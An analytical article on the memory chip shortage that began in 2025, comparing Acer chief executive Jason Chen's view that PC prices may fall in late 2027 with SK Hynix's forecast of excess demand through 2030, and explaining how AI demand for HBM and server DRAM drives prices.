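# Will the memory chip shortage last until 2030? Acer's chief executive against SK Hynix

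## How memory is made and priced, and why it became scarce

The memory chip shortage began in 2025 and had not ended by the autumn of 2026. Supply has been tight and prices have risen steeply, mainly because new data centres for artificial intelligence take a growing share of the world's memory output. PCs, phones, graphics cards and game consoles have become more expensive as a result. Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027* reported that Jason Chen, the head of the PC maker Acer, said in September 2026 that PC prices could begin to fall in late 2027, while SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, expects tight supply through 2030.

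### The kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of a computer, phone or server. It holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents vanish when the power goes off. NAND flash, which provides the storage in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), keeps its contents without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit. A laptop might have 16 gigabytes (GB) of DRAM and 512 GB of NAND flash. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM.

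DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of the DRAM in PCs and servers. DDR5 is faster, and the two do not fit the same slots, so a PC maker that runs out of one cannot simply plug in the other. LPDDR5X is a low-power relative of DDR5 for phones and thin laptops, and manufacturers usually solder it to the circuit board. Most server DRAM comes on larger plug-in modules called RDIMMs. All of these are conventional DRAM, which means all DRAM except HBM.

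HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor in the same package and transfers data much faster than a DDR5 module. Micron (2026) lists a data rate above 2.8 terabytes per second for its 12-layer, 36 GB stack of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production. A DDR5 module transfers about 50 to 100 gigabytes per second, according to Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair. AI processors need HBM's speed because they can calculate faster than memory can supply data, and the gap is widening. Micron engineer Raghu Sriramaneni said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the computing performance of AI processors roughly triples every two years, while HBM's data rate less than doubles (TrendForce, *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens*, 2026).

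### How AI demand reaches PC memory

The shortage starts with cloud providers, which run very large data centres. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce, estimates that their capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and that memory will account for 47% of it. Part of that share reflects higher prices rather than more chips, but memory makers still take notice of buyers this large.

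Memory makers cannot fill such orders by starting up idle factories. They make chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that pass through hundreds of steps in a clean room, and each factory can process a limited number of wafers a month. The same production lines make HBM and the standard DRAM for servers and PCs (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*), so making more of one leaves fewer wafers for the other.

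Each bit of HBM also displaces more than one bit of ordinary memory. HBM chips need extra area for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and a fault in one layer can spoil all twelve. In August 2026 Micron's executive vice-president Sumit Sadana said that making 100 bits of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, means giving up about 300 bits of DDR memory. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) adds that Micron expects the ratio to reach nearly four to one with HBM4E, which is due to ramp up in 2027. Sriramaneni also spoke of roughly three times as many wafers, and S&P Global (2026) reports that another Micron executive put the figure at more than three. These numbers all describe Micron's process, so the exact ratio at Samsung or SK Hynix may differ.

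Sriramaneni described a package with two AI processors and eight 12-layer HBM4 stacks. At 36 GB a stack, it holds 288 GB of HBM. If each gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of conventional DRAM, the same wafers could have yielded 864 GB of conventional DRAM, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. Making HBM instead reduces total memory output by 576 GB. At a ratio of four to one, the package would displace 1,152 GB of conventional DRAM, enough for 72 laptops.

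HBM accounts for only part of the shortage. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, rely heavily on a server's general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use conventional DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift from about one CPU for every four AI processors towards one for each, which raises demand for DDR5 and LPDDR5 as well as HBM. PC makers would therefore face competition for wafers even if HBM output stopped growing.

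Events in 2026 came close to testing this. By March, Micron's chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra was saying that margins on its other memory had overtaken those on HBM, according to TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026). In June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) cited South Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of lines to HBM4 and moving capacity towards commodity DRAM. This did not bring PC buyers relief, because servers had priority for commodity DRAM too. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) found that suppliers were still delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers for 2026 while shifting capacity towards servers, which left less for PCs.

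The shortage has also affected older chips. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* of 8 July 2026 reports that the big makers are abandoning DDR4 and that demand has moved to smaller Taiwanese producers, which are still building their new factories. NAND flash is scarce too, because some suppliers have converted clean-room space from NAND to DRAM and direct much of the remaining flash into SSDs for data centres.

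### Contract and spot prices

Most memory sells at contract prices, which PC makers, phone makers and cloud providers negotiate with the memory makers, usually each quarter. A PC maker may have agreed how many chips it will receive over a year and still have to negotiate their price every quarter.

Some buyers have gone further and signed long-term agreements that last several years. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reported in July that several American cloud providers had agreements limiting how much suppliers could raise prices. By the fourth quarter, price bands in these agreements had kept some sellers' server memory prices behind the market average, according to TrendForce findings relayed in 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026). The average contract price therefore includes prices paid by buyers both with and without this protection.

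The spot price is what traders and smaller firms pay for immediate delivery. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* describes a week in May 2026 when DDR5 sellers repeatedly raised their quotes and buyers with urgent orders to fill raised their bids, while DDR4 trade stayed sluggish. Spot prices react within days, so they can diverge from contract prices. Han (2026) reported in July, in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*, that DDR5 spot prices were still climbing as contract price increases slowed.

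Spot trading is thin, though. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 5 August reported that little was traded because buyers and sellers could not agree on a price. A spot price quoted in such a week is weak evidence of what a large PC maker will pay.

### Why factories are slow and prices jump

A new memory factory needs permits, a clean room, machinery and trained staff before it makes anything, and then months of trial production before customers approve the chips. The brokerage Moomoo lists construction times, permitting and a lack of skilled workers among the constraints discussed on Micron's June 2026 earnings call. Particle.news' *Micron Says AI Memory Demand Will Exceed Supply Through 2026* puts the opening of Micron's first new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and the first wafers from its new NAND factory in Singapore in the second half of 2028. Buying a site is hardly quicker.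 Micron expected to finish buying one in Tongluo, Taiwan, in the second quarter of 2026 and to get chips from it in late 2027 or 2028.

Until such plants open, makers can increase supply only by getting more bits from the wafers they already process. Demand also responds little to price, because a PC maker cannot ship a machine without memory and a cloud provider will not leave expensive processors idle to save on DRAM. If buyers cut their orders by 1% for each 10% rise in price, and supply falls 5% short of what they want, the price must rise by about 60% before orders match supply. Those figures are invented, but the second quarter of 2026 followed a similar pattern. DRAM makers' revenue rose 59.5% from the quarter before, while the number of bits they shipped grew only modestly, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. Nearly all of the increase must have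 come from higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products. Suppliers' stocks were at historic lows, so they could not draw on them to meet demand.

Stockpiling also raises demand while prices are rising. Sozinov reports in *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago* that PC makers were trying to build up more than ten weeks of memory stocks in case supply tightened further. Stockpiling reduces demand later, when the same companies stop ordering and use up what they hold.

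Memory prices can fall as sharply as they rise. A memory factory costs so much to build that its owner has good reason to keep it running when prices fall, so a small surplus can push prices down a long way. Fortune (2026) describes the industry's old pattern, in which prices spike, manufacturers overinvest, and the new supply floods the market and makes prices crash. Slow construction makes this worse, because a company that commits to a factory when prices peak gets its first chips years later.

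### The price rise from 2025 to September 2026

DDR4 prices rose first. According to Sozinov, the DDR4 contract price climbed every month from April 2025 to February 2026, paused, and started rising again in April 2026. I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* reported that TrendForce projected third-quarter 2025 price increases of 10 to 15% for conventional DRAM as a whole and 40 to 45% for consumer DDR4, with DDR5 rising more gently. At that stage, the problem seemed to come from the phasing out of an old product line.

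By early 2026 the shortage had spread to nearly everything. The table shows TrendForce's figures for the change in contract prices from the previous quarter. The figures for the first two quarters are from Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*, and those for the third are from TrendForce's July survey.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
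| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | about +60% |
| Q2 2026 (forecast) | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| Q3 2026 (forecast) | +13–18% | +10–15% |

If the two forecasts held, the compounded increases made conventional DRAM 3.4 to 3.8 times as expensive in the third quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025, and NAND flash about three times as expensive. Prices rose more slowly in the third quarter, which TrendForce attributed partly to PC and phone makers reaching the limit of what they could afford. It soon raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in PC memory prices from 15–20% to 18–23%.

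The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached a record $25 in August, 4.4 times the price a year earlier, according to Edaily's *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배* (2026). Edaily's *D램·낸드 가격 9월에도 사상 최고…상승 속도는 주춤* (2026) reported that average DRAM and NAND prices set records again in September, although the monthly rise was smaller. TrendForce expected DRAM prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter, but mostly more slowly.

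Shoppers saw even steeper rises for some products. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that 32 GB DDR5 kits had risen by an average of 363% since September 2025, and 2-terabyte SSDs of the fast NVMe type by 137%. The price tracker MemRadar (2026) shows almost the same rise for DDR5, 361% in the year to 27 September. The two sources differ widely on DDR4, where Burke, Williams and Thang report a 294% rise for 32 GB kits and MemRadar shows 119% across a broader set of products. MemRadar also shows DDR4 shop prices falling 7.8% over the six months to late September while the contract price climbed to its record, so retail and contract prices can move in opposite directions for months.

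### Three meanings of "shortage"

A shortage, in the plainest sense, means that a buyer cannot get chips, and this happened to some users of older memory. *AI發 D램 품귀 현상 DDR2까지 확산⋯3분기도 가격 상승 전망* (황, 2026) reported in June 2026 that buyers who had failed to secure DDR4 were turning to DDR3 and even DDR2, a standard more than twenty years old. Module makers, which buy chips and mount them on the circuit boards that go into PCs, were also at risk. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) described manufacturers tightening their supply in September.

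People also say "shortage" when chips are available but very expensive. Economists would call such a market balanced if high prices had driven away enough customers for suppliers to fill every remaining order. Phone makers were closer to this situation in the summer of 2026. They held 12 to 14 weeks of memory on average, felt less urgency about new quotations and had reached a stalemate with suppliers over price, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*.

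Analysts and memory makers often use "shortage" to mean excess demand, meaning that customers want more at the current price than the makers can supply. Ordinarily the price would rise until the gap closed, but a long-term agreement with a price ceiling can prevent that. SK Hynix forecasts excess demand for the years to 2030. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 22 July also projects it for 2027, as a negative "sufficiency ratio", a measure of supply against demand. The size of the gap depends on the price at which the forecaster counts demand, since a cloud provider that wants a million modules at today's price may want far fewer at twice that. The gap also differs between products. In TrendForce's July survey, server DRAM was undersupplied, while storage chips for phones, scarce a few months before, had become relatively abundant.

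## What Acer's chief executive said in September 2026

Jason Chen made his remarks on the morning of 19 September 2026, at a forum on AI and "Wangdao", the management philosophy of Acer's founder, Stan Shih. Reporters there asked him when PC prices would stop rising, according to 三立新聞網's *電腦漲勢見反轉？* (2026). He did not publish an estimate, and reports of his answers differ on important points.

The fullest account is *記憶體真的缺貨？* (2026), an article by the financial news service MoneyDJ that the Taiwanese business magazine 數位時代 reprinted. More detail comes from *存储紧缺部分改善 宏碁预判：PC价格2027年下半年反转* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 快科技, and from Natsu's *記憶體真的缺貨？* (2026), written for the Taiwanese outlet Upmedia. The English wording in TechRadar's *Is the RAM crisis overblown?* comes from the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News, via the hardware site VideoCardz.

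Acer's chairman and chief executive are the same person, Jason Chen, whose Chinese name is Chen Chun-sheng (陳俊聖). Harper (2026), in *When Will PC Prices Drop?*, mistook him for two people, crediting the forecast to Acer's chairman Chen Chun-sheng, "not to be confused with Acer CEO Jason Chen". Chen held senior sales and marketing jobs at the chipmakers Intel and TSMC before becoming Acer's chief executive in early 2014, according to the journalist 陳 (2026) in *宏碁（Acer）董事長暨執行長、同時也是台北市電腦公會（TCA）理事長——陳俊聖*.

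### Ample DDR4, scarce high-end parts

Chen's main claim about the present was that PC makers could get most of the memory they wanted. MoneyDJ reports him saying that supplies of DDR4 and ordinary DDR5 were quite ample and that DDR4 prices had begun to fall. Natsu reports that he went further and called DDR4 oversupplied. He described the market as a 高檔震盪混亂期, roughly "a chaotic period of swings at a high level", in which some sellers quote high prices while others hurry to sell cheaply, rather than as a general slump. 快科技 quotes him as saying that many people want to sell to Acer and few want to buy from it, the latter presumably a reference to PC customers.

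Chen's point about DDR4 prices fits retail prices, which had been slipping, better than contract prices, which had set a record in August. He may have been thinking of spot offers or of sellers clearing stock.

Chen named few parts that were really scarce. The example in 快科技 is LPDDR5X-9600, a fast grade of LPDDR5X that runs at 9,600 million transfers a second and is used in PCs with Nvidia's new N1 and N1X processors. Lee (2026), in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*, describes memory as tight only "at the high end of DDR5", which is a little imprecise because LPDDR5X is a separate product. Machines with these parts are expensive and sell in small numbers, so Chen expected the scarcity to have little effect on Acer's total shipments.

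Chen said CPUs had mostly stopped being a problem too, except for some "Small Core" processors for particular Microsoft projects. Harper reported instead that mid-range and cheaper CPUs were still hard to get, which may be a broad reading of the same remark. Either way, Chen's view had changed since May, when he called CPUs a worse bottleneck than memory, according to DIGITIMES's *Acer sees CPU shortages worse than memory as 2H24 PC market weakens*.

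DIGITIMES also reported in May that long-term supply agreements let Acer meet demand, and in June it published *Acer builds inventory to record high; price increases slowing*. MoneyDJ reported that Acer's inventory was still near its record high in September. A company with large inventories and supply agreements can get memory more easily than a small module maker that buys it week by week, so Chen's description of supply as "ample" may not have been true for everyone.

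### "Impossible" until 2030

Chen argued that new supply would prevent a long shortage. He said a chip factory usually takes one and a half to two years from ground-breaking to output. He dated the start of the shortage to the end of 2025 and, counting from then, expected the new capacity to be fully available around the middle of 2027. That date assumes that manufacturers broke ground as soon as memory ran short and that their factories take only a year and a half. If they take two years, the capacity would arrive at the end of 2027.

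Chen expected Chinese producers to add to the downward pressure on prices. 快科技 paraphrases him as saying that memory cannot stay short forever because chipmakers are expanding, above all in mainland China. His emphasis had changed since late 2025, when he pointed to China as a reason the shortage would drag on, according to the headline of DIGITIMES's *Acer CEO flags China's role in prolonging global memory shortage*.

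The year 2030 comes from a different report. TechRadar, following the Economic Daily News, quotes Chen as saying, "It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030!" This is a much stronger statement than the one in 快科技, that the shortage won't last forever. Hardly anyone disputes that, but ruling out 2030 contradicts several companies.

Chen does not name SK Hynix in any of the fuller accounts. He may well have had the company in mind, because its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had said on 27 August that it expected the shortage to run through the end of 2030, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). But others had made similar forecasts. TrendForce's *Lenovo Reportedly Sees Higher Memory Prices Becoming the New Normal Into 2030* (2026) reported in June that Lenovo, a PC maker like Acer, thought high memory prices might last into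 2030 and beyond. The chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, predicted another ten years of shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years*.

Harper presented Chen's "impossible" as a response to the Lenovo forecast, which Harper called a "decade-long shortage", although 2030 was less than five years away. TechSpot presented Chen as disagreeing with SK Hynix. The press, rather than Chen, seems to have chosen both opponents. SK Hynix fits better because Chen was complaining about companies that sell memory, and Lenovo buys it.

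The accounts also differ in how strong that complaint is. In the bluntest, *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears* (Morales, 2026), Chen claims that the big memory suppliers want to keep their high gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) for as long as possible. In the MoneyDJ account, he says only that some suppliers have extremely high margins, which he takes as a sign of how unusual this round of price rises is. In Natsu's account, he doubts suppliers' talk of ever-higher prices without attributing a motive to them, and in Lee's, he finds some price increases hard to justify.

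He also criticised "tech inflation" (科技通膨) beyond memory, with prices rising for SSDs, circuit boards, contract chipmaking, chip packaging and testing, and even the glass-fibre cloth inside circuit boards. The companies he criticised supply Acer, so Acer has its own reason to want people to expect lower prices.

### Acer's costs and PC prices

Chen also said Acer's memory might cost it less in 2027 than in 2026, according to both Natsu and 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖槓上哲哲！記憶體到底缺不缺？* (2026). Natsu refers to the "holding cost" (持有成本) of memory and SSDs, which here seems to mean what Acer paid for its inventory rather than the expense of storing it. 三立新聞網 refers to the average cost of memory.

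The average matters because Acer values its parts at a moving-average cost, according to MoneyDJ. Under this method, a company recalculates the average after each purchase and values every unit in stock at that price. Suppose it holds 100 memory modules bought at $60 and buys 100 more at $140, which makes the average $100. It then uses half of the modules and buys another 100 at $120. The market price has fallen by $20, but the average has risen to $110. The average falls only when new modules cost less than the average for the stock already held.

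Chen said Acer buys flexibly and had not hoarded cheap parts to wait for prices to rise. Two weeks earlier, 三立新聞網's *宏碁：記憶體漲幅減緩 低價庫存與AI地端商機支撐PC買氣* (2026) reported him saying that Acer had built up low-priced stock in advance to cope with rising costs. The two statements are compatible if he meant the stock was for building PCs and not for speculation. Cheap stock would also lower Acer's average cost in 2026, making it harder for the 2027 average to be lower still.

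PC prices would take longer to ease. Chen said Acer was still adjusting its prices every quarter and expected increases of about 5 to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on how much memory and storage a model has. That is $50 to $200 on a $1,000 laptop. MoneyDJ presents this as a range across models, while 快科技 calls it the average increase. MoneyDJ's reading is more plausible, because higher memory prices add far more to the cost of a machine with 64 GB of memory than to one with 8 GB.

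Acer's chief executive expected PC prices to keep rising into the first quarter of 2027, because changes in component costs take about half a year to reach them. The reports differ most on what happens after that quarter.

| Report | PC prices stop rising | PC prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| 數位時代 (MoneyDJ) | around mid-2027 | by the end of 2027, he hopes |
| 快科技 | mid-2027 (peak in average selling price) | possibly in the second half of 2027 |
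| 三立新聞網 | not given | possibly around mid-2027 |
| Natsu | second half of 2027 at the earliest | not given |
| Lee | not given | second half of 2027 |
| TechRadar | not given | from the middle of 2027 |
| Harper | not given | from the third quarter of 2027 |

The MoneyDJ version agrees best with Chen's reasoning. If component prices ease towards the middle of 2027 and PC prices follow half a year later, PCs get cheaper around the end of that year. For PC prices to fall by mid-2027, component prices would have to start easing around the end of 2026, which is earlier than he predicted. Chen presented all of these dates as hopes or possibilities and said the timing would depend on supply and demand.

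The peak reported by 快科技 is also a peak in the average selling price, which is revenue divided by the number of PCs sold. This average can fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price drops. The average matters to Acer because research firms expected PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, and Chen said higher average prices could keep revenue from falling as much. For example, if Acer sold 10% fewer PCs at a 10% higher average price, its revenue would fall by 1%.

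### The argument with Kuo Che-jung

Chen's remarks alarmed investors in Taiwan's memory companies. The most hostile reply came on 24 September from Kuo Che-jung (郭哲榮), an analyst at a Taiwanese investment-advisory firm, in 三立新聞網's *郭哲榮怒了！呼籲投資人「勿買宏碁股票」 重砲批董座陳俊聖不懂 AI* (2026). Kuo argued that AI is an irreversible global trend that is bound to keep memory in short supply, and that Chen had failed to see this. He compared Acer with Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer that moved into AI servers and whose share price rose eightfold. He suggested that Chen's view of memory might be sour grapes and told investors not to buy Acer shares.

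三立新聞網 presented the disagreement three days later as a duel between the two men. It repeated Chen's arguments from 19 September that more DDR4 and DDR5 was on the market, Chinese capacity was still coming online, and Acer's average memory cost would be lower in 2027.

Kuo's comparison with Wistron may help investors understand the two companies' strategies, but it is almost no help in judging the supply of memory. His argument about AI demand is better, because Chen's evidence came from the PC market, where cloud providers' orders can tighten supply again. But that argument is incomplete without a date, since demand can grow for decades and still fall behind supply for a year or two if enough factories open at once.

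Pan Chien-cheng, the head of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs controller chips for flash storage, also objected the same day. *記憶體到底缺不缺？* (吳, 2026) reports him as saying that only Acer isn't suffering. The remark was a jibe, but it points to a weakness in Chen's evidence, because a large buyer with plenty of stock may not be typical.

Other commentators thought investors had read too much into Chen's words. The analyst Chou Tai-yun (周代運) argued in 三立新聞網's *股民聽到「記憶體不缺」嚇壞！專家曝「3指標轉弱」才危險* (2026) that Chen's view applied only to PC memory, where prices were high but fluctuating, and that server memory and HBM remained in short supply. He advised against large sales of memory shares unless cloud providers' capital spending, HBM contract prices and memory companies' gross margins all weakened together. The financial commentator Yeh Yu-shuo (葉育碩) said in 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖吐「記憶體沒很缺」！專家警告1事* (2026)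 that supplies of some kinds of DDR5 were still tight, but that calling the whole market short was too simple.

### Which shortage Chen denies

Chen accepts that memory is expensive, and he was raising PC prices because of it. He says PC makers can get DDR4 and ordinary DDR5, but makes an exception for high-end parts. If DDR4 was oversupplied, as Natsu reports, demand for it did not exceed supply at September's prices.

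Chen's remark about 2030 is broader, because it rejects the forecast of lasting excess demand. Only his argument about new factories supports it, since Acer's purchases in 2026 are not evidence about the market in 2029. Those purchases are also weak evidence about servers or HBM, so Chen and SK Hynix could both have been right about the autumn of 2026, when a PC maker might have turned away sellers of DDR4 while a cloud provider waited for server modules. They are much less likely to both be right about 2029, because a manufacturer with unsold PC memory would have a strong reason to make server memory instead.

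## SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030

Since March 2026, executives at SK Hynix and its parent company have given several versions of this forecast, which differ on when the shortage will end and whose supply will fall short. In September, Chen seemed to be answering a version given about three weeks earlier.

### How the end date moved

In October 2025 SK Hynix told investors that HBM supply would stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent company, SK Group, appears to have been the first senior figure to mention 2030. He said in March 2026 that the shortage could last through that year, as The Korea Times' *SK chairman warns global memory shortage may last through 2030* (2026) reported. SK Hynix itself was more cautious on its April earnings call. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven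 memory shortages could last until 2027* (2026) likens that call to one in which Samsung warned of significant shortages through at least 2027.

Kwak made his longest-range forecast on 10 July, the day SK Hynix shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports that he expected 2027 to be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, and quotes him as saying that "customer demand will remain higher than our supply capacity even beyond 2030". The second prediction is only about SK Hynix's own capacity. The company, which had 58% of the world's HBM revenue in early 2026, could be unable to meet demand for years while the customers it turned away bought from Samsung or Micron.

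By 27 August Kwak had settled on an earlier date. At a press conference in Indiana, where SK Hynix was breaking ground on a packaging plant, he predicted a shortage until the end of 2030 and a "more balanced" market after that, according to the Korean business site The Investor. Money Today's *Memory shortage until the end of 2030* (2026) includes his caveat that no one can predict precisely how long it will last. Seong (2026), in *Kwak No-jeong*, wrote from the same event that Kwak gave no precise timeframe. Several other reporters give the end of 2030, including 황 (2026), who quotes Kwak directly in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어"*, so Seong may have been reporting a different answer.

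金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), published on 30 August, reports that Kwak saw little risk of oversupply and said any fall in demand would be slow. The wording is so close to his answers in Indiana that the remarks probably come from the same press conference. SK Hynix does not seem to have changed the forecast in September.

On 28 October the company repeated the forecast with its third-quarter results, this time for the memory market as a whole. It expected demand to exceed supply through 2030 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Some headlines use "until 2030", which could mean the shortage ends a year earlier. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) uses both phrases. Kwak said "end of 2030" in August, which supports the longer reading.

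SK Hynix therefore extended its forecast from 2027 to 2030 in twelve months. Part of the change is because the 2025 forecast covered only HBM. The company also says that demand has grown far more than it first expected. That is a fair reason to revise a forecast, but it also shows how much the company's view of demand can change in a year, and the new forecast looks four years ahead.

### Why supply would stay short

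SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, gave the reasons on the October earnings call. The two that concern supply are that advanced manufacturing processes are getting harder to put into production and that new factories take a long time to build. Much of the call appears in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

Memory makers have long increased output by shrinking memory cells so that each wafer holds more bits. SK Hynix's management said this method was reaching its limits just as HBM and other high-performance products were taking more resources to make. It argued that more investment and more factories do not automatically mean more supply. Micron's figures for how much ordinary memory HBM displaces support the claim about HBM.

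SK Hynix expects its Indiana plant to take three years from groundbreaking to volume production, longer than the one and a half to two years Chen assumed. Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) reports that the company broke ground in August 2026, plans to start running the clean room in the second half of 2028 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2029. The comparison is rough, because this is a packaging plant and the company's first HBM site in the United States. A memory factory next to existing ones in South Korea might be built faster.

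But supply is still growing. SK Hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM, measured in bits, in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third. Kim expected the industry to be able to meet DRAM demand growth of around 25% in 2027, about the same as in 2026, and NAND demand growth of just under 20%. If DRAM supply kept growing by 25% a year, output in 2030 would be about 2.4 times what it was in 2026. For the shortage to last, demand would have to grow almost as fast for four years.

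The shortage's end date is very sensitive to these growth rates. Suppose customers want 10% more DRAM than the industry can make, and their demand grows by 22% a year. Supply would catch up in about four years if it grew by 25% a year, but in a year and a half if it grew by 30%. The 10% gap and the 22% growth rate are invented, but nobody can forecast growth in supply or demand for 2029 to within five percentage points. The manufacturing and construction evidence supports a shortage in 2027 and perhaps 2028. After that, the forecast depends mostly on demand.

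### Why demand would keep growing

Kim cited market researchers who expected cloud providers' capital spending to rise by more than 60% in 2027 and their approved electrical capacity to more than double. He also cited a forecast that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure would grow by about 40% a year until 2030, to nearly four times its 2026 size. Kim expected PC and phone sales to fall because memory was expensive and scarce, but thought AI would more than make up for the drop.

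The figures for 2027 are forecasts, though they partly reflect plans that cloud providers have already made. Approved power is a more useful figure than spending, because spending also rises when memory gets more expensive. But a company can get power approved long before it has built the data centre that will use it. Ganglani reports that investors feared a slowdown in AI spending because of delays in data-centre construction and doubts about returns, and that SK Hynix shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. The figure of 40% growth a year until 2030 rests on the assumption that customers will find AI worth paying for on that scale.

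SK Hynix expects self-driving vehicles and robots to add to demand in the longer term. Kim did not estimate in the outlook how much memory they would need or when. This is the weakest reason given, and it applies to the years for which the company has the least other evidence.

SK Hynix also offered its order requests as evidence. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply. But requests made during a shortage can overstate what customers need. A company that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of its order may ask for 200, or ask two suppliers for 100 each. The requests show that HBM was scarce in October 2026, but the excess could shrink quickly once customers trust that they will get what they order.

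Some customers were considering HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve. Management took this as another sign of scarcity, because customers short of HBM could build more processors by putting less in each. It said next-generation chips would hold more, which would make up for much of the lost capacity. A 36 GB stack with twelve layers has 3 GB in each. If the new chips held 4 GB, eight layers would provide 32 GB. The change is probably a response to scarcity, but it also shows that AI companies can get by with less memory per processor when they have to.

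### A milder downturn

Kwak expected demand to level off or decline slowly in a future downturn, instead of collapsing, because of customised chips. In the past, he said in Indiana, memory makers sold only standard products and repeatedly made too much because they could not tell how much the market would want. SK Hynix develops HBM with the companies whose processors will use it, so it learns their plans early.

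Knowing a customer's plans helps a manufacturer decide how much to make. But the customer may be wrong about its own future sales, and SK Hynix would then have based its production plans on the same mistake. Customisation also makes a cancelled order harder to replace, because a chip designed for one company's processor may be no use to another. And SK Hynix still sells a great deal of standard memory, with shipments of DDR5 for servers rising by more than 40% in the third quarter.

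A fall in HBM orders would also affect the rest of the market, because SK Hynix could use the freed wafers for DDR5. By Micron's ratio, it could make about three gigabytes of conventional DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM that customers stopped buying, so even a gradual decline in HBM demand could push PC memory prices down quickly. Kwak may be right that SK Hynix's HBM business has become more predictable, but that doesn't mean the whole memory market has.

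### What the long-term agreements cover

SK Hynix's strongest evidence for its forecast is its long-term agreements. By late October it had signed them with 14 major customers, including large cloud providers. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, reports that they usually last five years and that the company was already discussing extensions with some customers. Prices follow the market within a range agreed in advance, and the terms vary by customer and product. Customers also pay deposits, which are meant to ensure that they place the orders they plan.

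These contracts cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also says that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but this claim is weaker than it sounds because the total includes volumes still under negotiation. Management said those talks were based on specific purchasing plans and were very likely to end in orders, though customers can still walk away. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, separates the contracted volumes from those under negotiation and adds that SK Hynix plans to keep a similar share of its capacity under contract in later years, leaving the rest free so that it can respond to the market.

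A five-year agreement signed in 2026 would run into 2031, so some contracts probably cover 2029 and 2030. SK Hynix has not said how much of its capacity in those years these contracts take up, and the period for which it claims to be sold out ends a year before the shortage it forecasts.

Even if all of 2030's supply were under contract, that would not prove that there will be a shortage. Customers would have promised to buy a certain amount, but they could keep that promise in a well-supplied market by paying the lowest price in the agreed range. Kwak offers the contracts as a sign of what customers expect. 杨 reports in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺，供不应求或持续至2030年后* that Kwak said in a second interview on 10 July that customers were signing because they believed the shortage would last longer. That is good evidence that they fear a shortage, but a cloud provider might also sign as insurance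 against one it thinks unlikely, because idle AI processors would cost it far more than overpriced memory.

If customers later want less memory, whether they keep to their contracts will depend largely on terms that SK Hynix has not published, including the minimum prices and the size of the deposits. If a customer has agreed to buy a million memory modules for at least $200 each and the market price falls to $150, keeping to the contract costs it an extra $50 million. With a $30 million deposit, it would lose less by leaving, unless SK Hynix can claim the difference in court. With an $80 million deposit, it would do better to keep buying. Customers that expect to need SK Hynix again may prefer to renegotiate.

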